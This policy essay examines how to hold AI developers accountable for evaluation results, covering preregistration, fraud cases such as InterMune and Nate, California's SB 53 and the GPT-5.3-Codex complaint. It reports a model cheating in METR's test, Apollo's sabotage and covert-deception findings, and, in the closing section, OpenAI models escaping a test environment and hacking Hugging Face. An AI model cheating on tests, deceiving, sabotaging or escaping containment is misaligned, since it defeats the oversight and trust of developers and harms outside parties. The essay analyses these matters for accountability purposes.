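AI evaluations have no such list. Take the invented company whose employee deleted the four highest of ten runs to keep a biological-weapons score below the 60% that required extra safeguards. A registry entry for that test might look like this:

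| In a clinical trial | In an AI evaluation | Invented entry |
|---|---|---|
| Drug and dose | Model version and safeguards | Release candidate 4, safety filter off |
| Who may take part | Tasks | 120 multiple-choice questions, with a sealed copy at a government institute |
| How patients get the treatment | Test harness | Internet access, 200,000 tokens per question |
| Number of patients | Number of runs | Ten |
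| Main outcome | Score and threshold | Mean accuracy, with extra safeguards at 60% |
| Statistical analysis plan | Rules for calculating and excluding results | Average all ten runs, and repeat a run only if the software crashes |

With this entry on file, readers would expect ten runs, so the employee could not just delete four. The employee would have to invent four replacements, which is riskier and much harder to pass off as a judgement call.

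The rules for excluding runs may be the most valuable part of the entry. In METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, the result depended mainly on how METR treated the runs in which the model cheated. A developer that registered in advance how it would treat such runs could not later pick the result it preferred, although the registered method could still be wrong.

The timing would have to be tighter than in medicine. A trial has few results 21 days after the first patient enrols, but a developer can finish an entire evaluation in an afternoon, so it would have to register before the first formal run. Waiting a year for results would also be too long, because customers may have moved on to a newer model by then. A more sensible deadline would be the model's release, with a fixed date for models that the company uses internally or abandons.

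### Proposals to preregister evaluations

Registering a study's hypotheses and analysis before seeing the results is called preregistration, and several researchers have proposed it for machine learning. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) offers a short template for studies that test how well a model predicts, partly to stop researchers from reusing test data without realising it. Carro, Burnell and colleagues have written *Prep-eval*, a preregistration protocol for AI evaluations, which Reuel and colleagues list as a manuscript under review in 2025.

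*Reproducibility* (2025) argues that AI conferences and journals should make preregistration mandatory, which none did at the time. It concedes that researchers in other fields find that preregistration causes stress and lengthens projects, though they recommend it overall. Such a mandate would not cover system cards, however.

The STREAM checklist, by McCaslin and colleagues, does apply to model cards. One of its requirements for full credit concerns preregistration, through a statement that the developer either makes public or shares with a credible third party. But a developer can publish a card without full credit, so the only penalty for skipping this step is a lower grade.

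*Aegix Pulse* (2026) describes a small example of preregistration. Its researchers were testing a system that generates personalised content while they were still improving it. Before the formal test, they fixed the dataset, the scoring rules and the stopping conditions. They also limited how many times they could modify the system and kept every failed attempt. Once they had seen the formal dataset, they could not use it to tune a later version and then present it as an independent test of that version.

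### Rehearsals, changing models and dangerous answers

A drug company can't easily rehearse a large trial in secret, because it needs hospitals, ethics committees and hundreds of patients, but an AI developer can run the same benchmark 50 times before registering an evaluation. If the developer then does a fresh run, as it should, registration still removes most of the best-of-*N* effect, because luck in the rehearsals doesn't carry over. But the developer can learn from the rehearsals which prompts and limits produce the score it wants, and register those. It could also pass off a rehearsal as the formal run. An outside body could make both tricks harder by inspecting the logs and choosing the final tasks from a hidden pool after registration.

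Developers also run so many tests during training that a registry of all of them would be useless. The exemption for Phase 1 trials suggests requiring registration only when a result supports a public claim or a decision to release a model. Companies would then be tempted to call any disappointing test exploratory. One remedy is to decide the label by date, so that a developer must call a score exploratory, however good, if the test wasn't registered beforehand.

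Changes to the model are easier to handle. A drug's formula normally stays the same during a trial, whereas a developer may retrain a model halfway through testing because of what the tests revealed, which is often the purpose of a safety test. The developer could register each new version as an amendment and keep the old version's results in the record. ClinicalTrials.gov already keeps earlier versions of its entries, so readers can see when a sponsor changed an outcome.

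Evaluations also have an advantage over trials, because outsiders can often repeat them cheaply. LMArena needed only a week to show that the downloadable Maverick ranked 32nd. Preregistration therefore adds little when a developer runs a public benchmark on a model that anyone can use. It is far more useful when the model is unreleased or the tasks are secret, because nobody else can rerun the test.

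Publication can also do harm in those same cases. If a developer publishes its questions, future models may train on the answers, and a detailed report on a biological-weapons test could help someone build a weapon. The developer could instead deposit the sensitive material with a government institute. But GSK had given its paediatric results to the FDA, and that did little to help doctors who relied on the journals. The public entry should therefore show at least that the test took place, which model it covered, and whether the score crossed the registered threshold.

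## Fraud prosecutions over reported results: InterMune, Cassava and Nate

When a company writes down in advance what a trial will measure, outsiders can compare its later claims with the plan. In 2009 such a comparison helped prosecutors convict W. Scott Harkonen, the former chief executive of the drug company InterMune, of wire fraud over one press release. Wire fraud can bring a prison sentence and is a crime in any industry, so the law already applies to AI developers. But a false result becomes fraud only when someone uses it to obtain money or property or, under securities law, to mislead people who buy or sell shares.

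### InterMune's press release

InterMune's drug Actimmune had approval for two rare childhood diseases. The company hoped to sell it for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a fatal scarring of the lungs, at about $50,000 per patient per year. It ran a double-blind trial against a placebo. The protocol's only primary endpoint, or main measure of success, was survival without any worsening of the lungs. The protocol ranked survival alone seventh among ten secondary endpoints, partly because there might be too few deaths for reliable statistics.

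The trial failed on all 11. The p-value on the primary endpoint was 0.52, meaning a drug with no effect would produce a difference at least that large about half the time. InterMune had set the conventional limit for statistical significance, 0.05. These figures come from the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (2013), which is the prosecution's account but relies on evidence a jury and two courts had accepted.

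The result for deaths was more promising, with a p-value of 0.084, so InterMune's chief biostatistician checked deaths among patients with better lung function and got 0.024. Harkonen then had him divide the patients into mild, moderate and severe cases, and combining the mild and moderate cases gave 0.004. These categories have no standard definitions, so InterMune could choose the cutoffs. According to evidence at Harkonen's trial, he said that the biostatistician would "cut that data and slice it" until the company had the results it wanted.

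| Patients | Deaths on Actimmune | Deaths on placebo | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16 of 162 (10%) | 28 of 168 (17%) | 0.084 |
| Mild to moderate IPF | 6 of 126 (5%) | 21 of 128 (16%) | 0.004 |
| Severe IPF | 10 of 36 (28%) | 7 of 40 (18%) | – |

Schachtman Law's *The (Clinical) Trial by Franz Kafka* (2012), a blog post critical of the prosecution, gives the totals. The third row is the first minus the second. The severely ill patients died more often on the drug. With so few patients, that could easily be chance, but it is an odd result for a drug that supposedly saves lives in milder cases.

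In August 2002 InterMune issued a press release headlined "InterMune Announces Phase III Data Demonstrating Survival Benefit of Actimmune in IPF". A second line read "Reduces Mortality by 70% in Patients with Mild to Moderate Disease". InterMune admitted in the release that the primary endpoint was not significant. It did not mention that all ten secondary endpoints had failed too, or that it had picked the mild-to-moderate subgroup after seeing the data.

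Much of the evidence of intent concerned how Harkonen prepared the release. The head of the trial's outside monitoring committee, InterMune's chief medical officer and an FDA official had each warned him about the results. He let nobody with clinical or statistical training review a complete draft, and led the company's general counsel to believe that they had. He also told the biostatistician not to send the FDA every subgroup analysis, because sending them all would look like a search for a better result.

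The jury convicted Harkonen of wire fraud and acquitted him of misbranding the drug. The court sentenced him to three years' probation, including six months of home confinement, and fined him $20,000. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Affirms Conviction and Sentence in InterMune Pharmaceutical Marketing Fraud Case* (2013) reports that the government also excluded him from federal health programmes for five years.

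### Free speech and scientific opinion

Harkonen appealed, arguing that the First Amendment protected his press release. The Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction in March 2013. It held that the Constitution does not protect fraudulent speech and that the evidence supported the jury's finding that the release was fraudulent. Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit's Harkonen Decision Does Not Undermine Recent Second Circuit Precedent* argues that the ruling therefore did not affect the protection of truthful drug promotion.

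He also argued that he had only drawn a scientific conclusion on which reasonable people could differ. The court agreed that "genuine debates of any sort are, by definition, not fraudulent", but said that his argument amounted to a claim of innocence, which the jury had rejected. His defence had called no qualified witness to dispute the prosecution's statistics. He submitted expert statements on p-values and subgroups at sentencing, too late for the jury to consider. A jury that heard statisticians on both sides might have decided differently.

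Harkonen's lawyer warned, as Scrip reported, that the decision cast doubt on "many opinions routinely offered in the publications of scientists". That seems exaggerated for scientists who explain their methods. In *ONY v. Cornerstone*, a different appeals court refused to treat a disputed scientific conclusion as false advertising when the article accurately described its data and methodology. InterMune's readers had no such description. This suggests that an AI developer that scores a benchmark in an unusual way runs little risk of a fraud charge if it discloses the method next to the score.

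The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in December 2013, and President Trump pardoned Harkonen in January 2021. The pardon did not overturn the courts' reasoning, but the Ninth Circuit's decision doesn't bind judges in later cases because it was unpublished.

According to FDA Law Blog, InterMune began a new trial in 2003 to test the subgroup claim in patients with mild to moderate IPF, and announced in 2007 that it was stopping the trial because the drug did not benefit them. The 70% figure was therefore most likely due to chance. The conviction depended on what Harkonen knew in 2002, so it didn't require this later result.

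### Cassava's selected data

Cassava Sciences faced similar allegations over its Alzheimer's drug simufilam, but the case ended in a civil settlement. In September 2020 the company reported that patients on the drug had improved by up to 46% compared with placebo on tests of cognition. It then raised $260 million, according to Fierce Biotech's *Cassava, former execs ink SEC deal to resolve allegations*.

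Four years later, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, charged Cassava and two former executives with misleading investors. Bloomberg Law's *Cassava to Pay $40 Million to SEC Over Alzheimer’s Drug Claims* (2024) reports the SEC's main allegation, that Cassava published results from hand-selected data in which patients' memories improved, although the full data set showed no measurable progress.

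Cassava agreed to pay $40 million, less than a sixth of what it had raised after publishing the results, without admitting or denying the allegations. Awesome Capital's *Cassava Sciences Resolves SEC Investigation* (2024) reprints the company's statement, which describes the charges as based on negligence, so the settlement doesn't establish that anyone at Cassava meant to deceive investors.

The SEC (2024) also charged Hoau-Yan Wang, a university scientist and Cassava consultant, with manipulating the trial's results. Separately, prosecutors had indicted Wang in June 2024, alleging that he used fabricated data to win NIH grants. They reportedly dropped that case in 2025, before it reached a jury.

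### Nate's automation rate

Nate was a start-up with a shopping app that supposedly used AI to complete purchases on any retailer's website. In April 2025 the SEC sued its founder, Albert Saniger, and prosecutors in New York charged him with securities and wire fraud. The details below are their allegations, and Saniger has pleaded not guilty.

In February 2020 a venture fund considering an investment asked Saniger how often a human had to step in. In a reply quoted in the SEC's (2025) complaint, he put the success rate of automation alone at 93% to 97%, assuming users who represented the entire world, and above 99% for the sites that Nate's target customers used most. According to the SEC, contract workers in the Philippines and elsewhere were completing virtually all orders by hand at the time. In June 2021 an employee confirmed to Saniger in a Slack message that the automation rate was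 "essentially zero".

Before the fund invested, one of its employees also tested the app by making a purchase, and the order went through. But the SEC alleges that Saniger kept engineers on standby during demonstrations and gave them a list of potential investors' email addresses, so that workers could complete those people's orders promptly. An outside evaluator who tests an AI model over the internet can be misled in the same way, because they see the answers but not what produced them.

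*Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York) says that Saniger restricted access to a dashboard showing the automation rate and told people the figure was a trade secret. Within five weeks of his reply about the success rate, two funds invested $4 million each. Nate raised over $42 million in total, and Saniger also sold $3 million of his own shares. The company closed in January 2023, after a news article questioned its use of AI, and investors got nothing back.

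Saniger's lawyers could argue that the 93–97% figure came with so many conditions that it was plainly hypothetical. The conditions don't help much if the real rate was near zero, since they would have to explain almost the entire gap. The Slack message came 16 months after the reply, so it is less useful to prosecutors than it looks. Prosecutors will need the earlier updates in which, according to the SEC, engineers told Saniger the AI did not yet work, to prove what he knew in 2020.

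Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, calls the case the first about a company's AI claims to head for trial instead of a settlement. As of June 2026, Saniger was free on a $250,000 bond, pretrial motions were due in September, and the criminal court had scheduled a status conference for 5 November. A plea or ruling could change the case's status, so anyone citing it should check the docket for *United States v. Saniger*, No. 25-cr-00157.

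The same note covers Kubient, an advertising company. The SEC alleged that Kubient's offering documents advertised test results for its AI fraud detector although the company had analysed no actual data. The chief executive pleaded guilty in a separate criminal case and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison. The case comes close to punishing someone for fabricating an AI evaluation, but it is an imperfect precedent because prosecutors described the crime as accounting fraud.

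The SEC has continued to bring such cases. Legal 500's *Three New SEC Cases Show Continued Scrutiny Of AI-washing Claims* (2026) describes a September case against a supposed trading platform that claimed 98% accuracy for its AI signals. According to the SEC, the platform never made a trade.

### What prosecutors would have to prove about a safety score

In the earlier hypothetical, a company's employee deleted the four highest of ten runs on a test of biological-weapons knowledge. The system card reported 55% "across all runs" instead of 61%, which kept the model below the 60% threshold for extra safeguards. Suppose a venture fund also read the card and bought $50 million of the company's shares, and a bank signed a $2 million contract to use the model.

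Prosecutors could consider wire fraud charges under 18 U.S.C. 1343. Prosecutors and the SEC could both consider Rule 10b-5, the main US rule against securities fraud.

| Element | Wire fraud | Rule 10b-5, in an SEC suit | The invented case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | A scheme to defraud that involves a material falsehood | A material false statement, a misleading half-truth or a deceptive scheme | "55% across all runs" |
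| What it must concern | Money or property | The purchase or sale of a security | The bank's $2 million or the fund's $50 million for wire fraud, but only the fund's shares for Rule 10b-5 |
| State of mind | Intent to defraud | Knowledge or recklessness | What the employee and the executives knew |
| Means | An interstate electronic communication | Interstate commerce, the mail or a stock exchange | Publishing the card online |

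Prosecutors and the SEC would not have to prove that the fund or the bank relied on the score, although investors who sue for damages under Rule 10b-5 must prove both reliance and a loss. Even in a government case, reliance is good evidence that the score was material. An email in which the fund asked about biological risk before investing would also be evidence of materiality, as the question about human involvement may be in Nate's case.

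The difference between 55% and 61% might matter to a reasonable investor. The company would probably argue that it could not, because the scores are within each other's margin of error. But the company had chosen 60% as the point at which it would spend money on safeguards and perhaps delay the launch, and an investor might care a good deal about that delay, more than about the score.

The bank's fees count as property even if the model was worth what the bank paid. The Supreme Court held in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025) that wire fraud requires no intent to cause a financial loss if a lie induced the victim to pay. A regulator's approval usually doesn't count as property, because the court has previously decided that neither an unissued government licence nor a person's right to accurate information is property. The wire fraud case would therefore be weak if the company had lied only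 to keep a regulator from objecting. This leaves a serious gap in how wire fraud law covers false safety scores, since the people at risk from a dangerous model may never have bought anything from its developer.

Intent is likely to be the hardest element to prove. Deleting old logs is routine, but deleting only the four highest runs after learning about the 60% threshold is hard to explain innocently. Prosecutors would look for the kind of evidence they had against Harkonen, such as warnings from colleagues and attempts to keep experts away from the draft. They would also look for a link to money, because an employee who only wanted to avoid an awkward meeting falsified a result but did not necessarily intend to defraud anyone.

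An executive who ignored a warning about missing runs might be reckless, and the SEC can bring a case under Rule 10b-5 for recklessness. One who carelessly failed to check might still be liable under section 17(a) of the Securities Act of 1933, parts of which cover negligent false statements that bring in money from a sale of securities.

The words "across all runs" make the case much easier. Without them, the card would still be misleading if readers took the remaining six runs for the whole test, and Rule 10b-5 covers half-truths like that. The rule does not cover pure silence, so if the company had published nothing about the test, investors would have no claim under it unless the silence made something else the company had said misleading.

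### After a stock-market listing

Securities fraud law applies to private companies too, as the charges over Nate show. A listing increases the risk because far more people buy the shares, and most of them cannot question the company first. The SEC also requires listed companies to publish regular reports, which senior executives must certify.

Investors in a listed company can also sue more easily. Since *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), courts have presumed that a share price in an efficient market reflects material public statements, so buyers can bring a class action over a false score without each proving that they read the system card. If the false score appears in the registration statement, which a company files before selling shares to the public, section 11 of the Securities Act lets buyers sue the company without proving its state of mind, so it could be liable even for an honest mistake.

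Anthropic became fully subject to these rules when it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 under the ticker ANT. It sold about 980 million shares at $83 each (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026). Up to 20% of them were for retail investors (Revell, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, 2026). OpenAI was still privately held in early October 2026, so its status needs checking before anyone applies these rules to a later statement.

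If a listed developer had 980 million publicly traded shares at $111.50, Anthropic's opening price, and correcting a false safety score cut the price by 5%, shareholders would lose about $5.5 billion. Only those who bought while the false score was affecting the price could claim, and only for the part of the fall that the correction caused, but even a tenth of the total loss would be far more than Cassava's $40 million.

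General promises about safety carry less legal risk than scores. On the day of the listing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that the company would take whatever time it needed to be confident that its models were safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Courts often find such statements too vague for an investor to rely on and dismiss claims over them. A score of 55% "across all runs" is specific enough to be disproved from the logs.

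### False statements to a federal testing body

Lying to the government can be a crime even if nobody pays or invests anything. Under 18 U.S.C. 1001, it is an offence to knowingly and willfully make a materially false statement in a matter within the jurisdiction of the federal government. A statement is material if it could naturally influence a decision by the body that received it. The speaker need not be under oath, and the officials need not have believed the statement. The maximum sentence is usually five years in prison.

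This could fill part of the gap that wire fraud leaves. Suppose the invented company sends its 55% figure to NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and states that the figure covers all ten runs. Testing models is one of CAISI's official functions, so the statement would probably fall within federal jurisdiction even if the company had volunteered it. The statement would be material if CAISI could use the figure to decide which further tests to run or what to tell other agencies. If CAISI had no decision to make and just filed the figure away, the company would have a better defence.

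A developer could also lie about which model it had supplied. If it gave CAISI a specially tuned version and called it the release version, it could have committed a crime even if every score CAISI measured was accurate. But an executive who believed a false statement and passed it on would not have acted knowingly. Prosecutors generally also have to show that the speaker knew the conduct was unlawful. If the government was paying for the model, the False Claims Act might also apply, and it requires less proof of intent.

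Section 1001 is weaker against omissions, because concealing a fact is normally a crime only if the person had a legal duty to disclose it, for example under a regulation or on a government form. A company that sent CAISI six good runs without claiming that there were no others might not have violated the statute. CAISI could make such omissions much riskier by asking every developer to state in writing how many runs it did and which ones it left out.

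## California's SB 53 and the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, bans some false statements about AI risk even if nobody pays, invests or applies for a grant because of them. It also requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, and within six weeks a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex.

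### What developers must publish

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as one that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

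| Document | Who must produce it | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework, including risk thresholds, safeguards and the use of outside testers | Large frontier developers | The public |
| Basic transparency report for each new model, including its release date and intended uses | All frontier developers | The public |
| Summaries, in the same report, of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent of third-party evaluators' involvement | Large frontier developers | The public |
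| Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments for models the company uses internally | Large frontier developers | California's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
| Reports of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days of discovery | All frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |

A developer can put the transparency report in its system card, so part of a formerly voluntary document is now a legal requirement. But the law requires only summaries. It encourages but does not require industry best practice, so a card could probably comply without reporting the number of runs or the margin of error that STREAM calls for. The duty also covers only assessments that the developer conducts under its own framework. A developer could therefore leave out a disappointing test by calling it exploratory.

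Developers must send the summaries on internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. They may redact public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. These records could help investigators, but the duty doesn't cover evaluation logs that never appeared in a document.

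*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a law under which the state trusts companies to manage risks and disclose their evidence while government bodies verify their claims. The provisions for verification are much less developed than the rest. Nothing in the act lets the Office of Emergency Services demand an evaluation's logs or rerun a test, and the report concludes that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

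### Which false statements count

SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading" statement about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. It also prohibits large frontier developers from making such a statement about whether they have implemented or complied with their frameworks. Both bans apply beyond official documents, so a statement in a blog post or an interview could violate the law.

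The bans do not apply to a statement made in good faith that was also reasonable under the circumstances. A chief executive who sincerely repeated a false score could still expose the company to a penalty if nobody had taken reasonable care to check it. Carelessness can therefore be enough for a violation, whereas the federal research misconduct rules require at least recklessness and wire fraud requires intent. SB 53 does not specify whether the state or the developer has to prove that a statement was reasonable.

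A reader commenting on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* warns that the ban gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. This concern is fair for interviews and voluntary research posts, but it applies less to system cards, because a large developer that leaves out a required summary also breaks the law. Companies may still make the summaries as short and vague as they can.

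### Three invented statements

The invented company from earlier promised extra safeguards for any model that scored 60% on a biological-weapons test. Suppose it is a large frontier developer, the promise is in its published framework, and its system card contains three statements.

> The model's mean score on the biological-weapons test was 55% across all ten runs.

The true mean was 61%, and an employee deleted the four highest runs. SB 53 very likely covers this statement. Expert-level help with biological weapons is one of the dangers the law lists, and the false score is material because it kept the model below the threshold for extra safeguards. The company could argue that a quiz score is not evidence about the chance of 50 deaths, but its own framework uses the score to judge that risk. Executives who didn't know about the deletion might have acted in good faith, but the employee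 did not, and courts often hold companies responsible for what employees do in their jobs. The state could also allege that the company broke its framework by releasing the model without the extra safeguards.

> The model solves 85% of the problems on a popular coding benchmark.

The true figure is 70%. SB 53 probably doesn't cover this lie, even if the company made up the number to win customers, because a coding score isn't normally a statement about catastrophic risk. The law might apply if the company used the score as evidence about danger. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, includes software-engineering tests in its assessment of whether the model could speed up AI research. In a risk assessment, an understated score would be more worrying than an inflated one.

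> In our final test, the safety filter blocked all 200 requests for help with biological weapons.

This is true, but the company had already run the same test four times, and the filter let through about ten requests each time. The statement concerns how the company manages catastrophic risk, and the ban covers misleading statements as well as false ones. The company's best defence would be that it had repaired the filter after the fourth run, so the earlier failures no longer applied to the product. If it had changed nothing and kept testing until it got a perfect result, the omission would be hard to call reasonable.

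If the company had never mentioned the filter test, it would not have made a misleading statement. The omission could still violate the duty to summarise results, but only if the test was part of a risk assessment under the framework.

### Whistleblowers and penalties

The state would probably learn about the deleted runs only from someone inside the company. SB 53 protects employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It covers reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem, but not to a journalist. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the act. A biosecurity tester who found that the company had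 deleted runs could therefore report the false score without proving that the model was dangerous.

Large developers must also offer an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to anyone who files one, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. They don't share a report with an officer or director it accuses.

An employee who suffers retaliation for making a report can sue. If they were dismissed, for example, they have to show that the report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company must then show by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have dismissed them anyway. A court can order the company to pay the legal fees of an employee who wins.

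An engineer who works only on coding benchmarks may not qualify for these protections, though California's general whistleblower law also covers reports of SB 53 violations. An earlier draft of the bill covered contractors, but legislators removed them, according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature. SB 53's protections therefore don't cover outsiders a developer hires to run its tests. SB 53 also offers whistleblowers no reward, unlike the False Claims Act.

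Penalties depend on severity and can reach $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for them. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) confirms that private parties cannot sue over noncompliance. A customer who relied on the false biology score would have to sue under another law.

An earlier draft set the maximum penalty at $10 million. An analysis for the California State Assembly lists both that cut and the new exception for good-faith, reasonable statements. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lawmakers weakened the bill after the tech industry lobbied them. The final maximum is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company that could owe it. On paper, a sponsor that withholds clinical trial results for a year after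 a formal notice can owe over five times as much.

The law doesn't define what counts as a single violation. If the invented company repeated its 55% figure in a system card, a blog post and an interview, the state might claim three violations or one. The penalty clause also names only large frontier developers, although the first ban applies to smaller ones too.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

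OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. It was the first launch that OpenAI treated as "High" in the cybersecurity category of its *Preparedness Framework*, its internal policy on dangerous capabilities. The High rating is for models that can automate either attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of important software flaws.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) bases the model's High rating for cybersecurity on three sets of tests. In one, the model carried out complete attacks on simulated networks in 12 of 15 scenarios, up from eight for its predecessor. A scenario counted as a success if at least one of 16 attempts worked, so the result does not show how reliably the model can complete an attack. The card calls the rating a precaution because OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was High but could not rule it out. Sam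 Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was less careful and called GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", according to Fortune (2026).

The card also describes safeguards against misuse. OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations, acted against suspicious accounts, and asked frequent users of risky features to verify their identity.

Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI's framework also calls for protections against misalignment in models with high cyber risk. These protections are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI appeared to have released GPT-5.3-Codex without them.

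OpenAI argued that the framework requires these protections only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for extended periods). It did not claim to have applied them. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the system card. OpenAI maintained that the model lacked such autonomy, citing indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts, and said it was confident that it had complied with SB 53.

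Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied on X that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me." The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear wording before the release. It also pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an April 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, gives some independent support to the claim that the wording was unclear. Its list of what a High cyber rating would require included misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use, but qualified them with "probably". The post appeared ten months before the dispute, so OpenAI did not invent the uncertainty for its defence. But the post does not suggest that the safeguards also depended on autonomy. If its reading is right, the duty would arise when OpenAI's own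 staff used the model widely, which outsiders would find harder to check than a public release.

The evidence on autonomy is also mixed. OpenAI writes in the system card that the network tests suggest "improved long-horizon autonomy". This is awkward for OpenAI, although a model can improve and still fall short of a threshold. However, the model solved none of the separate multi-stage attack scenarios that the security firm Irregular gave it.

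A bigger weakness in OpenAI's position is that it used two standards of proof. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that out, but as lacking long-range autonomy because the indirect tests hadn't shown any, even though it admitted that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy. If OpenAI had been equally cautious about autonomy, it might have had to apply the safeguards even on its own reading.

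The missing safeguards could have mattered in practice. According to the system card, the model scored 0.88 out of 1 on sabotage tests run by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, up from 0.75 for GPT-5.2. The tests told the model to commit sabotage, so they measured its ability rather than its inclination. Apollo also tested for covert deception and found low but non-zero rates.

The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No public enforcement action over the complaint appears to have followed by early December 2026, so the Midas Project's claim remains an allegation. The state sued OpenAI in November over a separate incident, but CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* lists the grounds as public nuisance and unfair competition, not SB 53.

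### Enforcing a framework that the developer wrote

SB 53 makes a large developer's promises binding but lets the developer decide what to promise. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, described the law's requirements to Nolan as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly". The framework must describe the company's approach to ten topics, including thresholds and safeguards, but the state doesn't set either.

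The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint involves two possible violations: failing to comply with OpenAI's framework and making a misleading statement about compliance. Ambiguity in the framework affects them differently because the good-faith exception applies only to the second. To rule on the first, a court would have to decide what the framework required. On the second, OpenAI could win even if the court preferred the Midas Project's reading, as long as OpenAI's own reading was reasonable and sincere.

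Courts sometimes interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it. SB 53 has no such rule for frameworks, but it does tell courts to interpret the act broadly to achieve its purposes. That might lead a judge to interpret an ambiguous framework against the developer that wrote it, but nobody has tested this.

The state might also have to prove facts that only the developer can measure. If OpenAI's reading is correct, the case would depend on whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy, and OpenAI has only indirect tests for that. The central promise in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also depends on judgement. OpenAI promises not to deploy a High model until the risks are "sufficiently minimized", and an internal group of its leaders recommends which safeguards are enough.

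Nolan treats the *Preparedness Framework* as binding, but OpenAI might argue in court that another document is its official framework under the act. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also sets out how the company assesses severe risks, and its thresholds of 50 deaths and $1 billion closely match those in SB 53.

A company could avoid most of this with a more precise promise, such as this invented one:

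> If we treat a model as High in cybersecurity for any reason, including precaution, we will apply the five misalignment safeguards listed below before we release it or give more than 100 employees access. This applies however autonomous the model is.

The state could check a specific promise against release dates, access records and the list of safeguards. That would make it much easier to prove that the company had broken the promise, so SB 53 gives developers a reason to prefer vague ones. According to Ziosi and colleagues, one of the main choices California still faces is how detailed frameworks should be.

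Developers can also change their promises, and SB 53 gives them 30 days to publish a materially modified framework and explain the change. OpenAI could therefore have openly added the autonomy condition to its framework. That would have been a better way to clarify the framework than a passage in the system card for the model whose release OpenAI was defending.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the laws of California and Illinois, which all rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. (Illinois's SB 315 also requires independent audits.)

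Unlike SB 53, the bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited large developers from making false or materially misleading statements or omissions in their safety documents only if they did so *knowingly*. Under that wording, executives who carelessly repeated the 55% biology score would probably not have broken the law, unless a court attributed the employee's knowledge to the company. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's. The final version seems to drop the knowledge requirement and exempt reasonable statements made in good faith, but this reading needs to be checked against the amended text.

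The amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. A company that committed three violations could owe up to $7 million in New York and $3 million in California. As in California, the attorney general enforces the law. The RAISE Act appears to have no whistleblower provisions, so AI employees in New York would have to rely on general labour law.

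### OpenAI's call for a stronger law

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked the model-hosting site Hugging Face. On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's proposal to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for behaviour that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development.

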